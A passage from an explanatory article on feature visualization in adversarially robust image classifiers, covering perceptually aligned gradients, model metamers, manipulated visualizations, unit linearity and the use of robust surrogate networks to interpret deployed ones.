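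It is less clear whether the gradients have to be meaningful to people. The ResNet-18 was right 46.63% of the time under attack after being trained to point every "frog" gradient at a single arbitrary frog, even though one frog is a crude guide to what makes an image more frog-like. Any target that keeps the gradient from following faint, scattered patterns might help. Ganz and colleagues also judged by eye whether the gradients were meaningful, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

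This kind of training brings back a problem that learned priors cause in feature visualization. If a network learned its gradients from a diffusion model, a realistic feather in its "bird" image may come from the diffusion model's knowledge of birds. Unlike a feather that a generator adds during the ascent, this feather reflects how the network itself responds. But the image is poor evidence that networks trained only to classify birds learn feathers.

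*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) aims for networks that classify accurately, resist attacks and generate images. It builds on energy-based models, which are trained to assign low energy to images like the training data and high energy to others, including adversarial examples. A classifier's scores can define this energy.

### Different images with the same activations

Images can also look different to people but nearly the same to a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph in one layer of a network, whether or not the two look alike. To make one, the computer records the photograph's activations in that layer, then starts from noise and uses gradient descent to match them.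 Every later layer then produces nearly the same activations too.

People sorted each metamer into one of 16 categories. They did well on metamers from the early layers of ten ordinary vision networks but were near chance on those from the last layers. Many of these late-layer metamers looked like noise, although the network assigned them to the same class as the original photograph.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all five networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, but training with random image changes of the same size did not. A smoothness penalty on the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet also helped, though less than adversarial training. People still recognised metamers from the robust networks' late layers less reliably than photographs.

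More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers, either. Across 26 ordinary and robust networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups of networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (*P* = 0.099).

Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version smoothed the signal before each downsampling step to reduce aliasing. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and added noise. The way a network downsamples, which also causes checkerboards in its gradients, therefore seems to affect how recognisable its metamers are, separately from its robustness.

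Similar mismatches occur in transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) describes images that look identical but have very different activations, and unrelated images that have the same activations.

Metamers limit what a clear visualization can establish. If visualizing a unit in a robust network produces a recognisable dog, this shows that such an image can activate the unit, but not that only dogs can. An image people don't recognise might produce the same activation. Feature visualization constrains the image even less than metamer synthesis does, because it specifies the activation of one unit rather than a whole layer.

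Geirhos and colleagues found other limits in a robust ResNet-50. A small classifier trained to distinguish an ordinary InceptionV1's visualizations from photographs could also distinguish the robust network's visualizations from photographs, with 99.19% accuracy. They also altered the robust network so that every unit in a layer had nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy fell only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

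To do this, they added units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at the higher activations that ascent usually reaches. This was harder than in an ordinary network, because the activations from visualizations and photographs were closer together. For some units, a few photographs produced higher activations than the visualization. This favours robust networks, since their visualizations seem to be less extreme.

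### Do straighter paths give better pictures?

A maximum reveals more about a simple function than about a complicated one, so units that behave more linearly might be easier to interpret. This could be another advantage of robust networks, which tend to be more linear around photographs than ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether more linear units are easier to interpret, using 84 units of the ordinary InceptionV1. Earlier experiments had measured how well people could predict these units' responses using visualizations.

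For each unit, they ran 512 steps of ascent from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. A perfectly linear unit would have the same gradient everywhere, so the angle would always be zero. Units with smaller angles at the start of the path tended to be easier for people, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (*P* = 0.001). The relationship weakened when they included later steps.

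They also measured how far each path strayed from a straight line between its first and last images. This did not detectably correlate with people's scores (correlation 0.02, *P* = 0.86). They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and the result depends on which part of the path one examines. Linear units may also be easier to predict for some other reason, such as responding to simple colours or textures. A stronger test would be to train networks to be more linear and see whether people's predictions improve.

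### Choosing which network to visualize

If the deployed network is itself robust, plain gradient ascent is a sensible first step, followed by the usual checks on photographs. A robust network is also useful for studying the data, since its visualizations can suggest which visible patterns distinguish a class, without using a regularizer that might have added those patterns.

More often, the deployed network is an ordinary one, and the robust network would be a copy trained to give better pictures. Class scores in the two networks can be matched by their labels, but hidden units have no labels, so there is no reason to expect channel 143 in one network to detect the same thing as channel 143 in the other.

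Fine-tuning the deployed network instead of training a new one might preserve more of its units, but it can still change how the network works. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) examined transformers fine-tuned on distortions such as blur. The fine-tuned transformers tended to reach the correct class at an earlier layer than the original network did.

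The accuracy figures imply that Engstrom's ordinary ResNet-50 was right and the robust one was wrong on at least 18% of the ImageNet test photographs. Visualizations of the robust network can't explain the ordinary network's successes on those photographs.

Visualizations of a robust network can still suggest what to test in the deployed network. If the robust network's "school bus" image shows a black stripe on yellow panels, a researcher can check whether the deployed network's "school bus" score falls when the stripe is missing from photographs of buses.

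The absence of a pattern is much weaker evidence. If the robust network's image contains no faint texture, the deployed network may still depend on one, because adversarial training trains a network not to depend on such patterns. A researcher looking for this dependence has to visualize the deployed network itself, even though the image will be harder to read.
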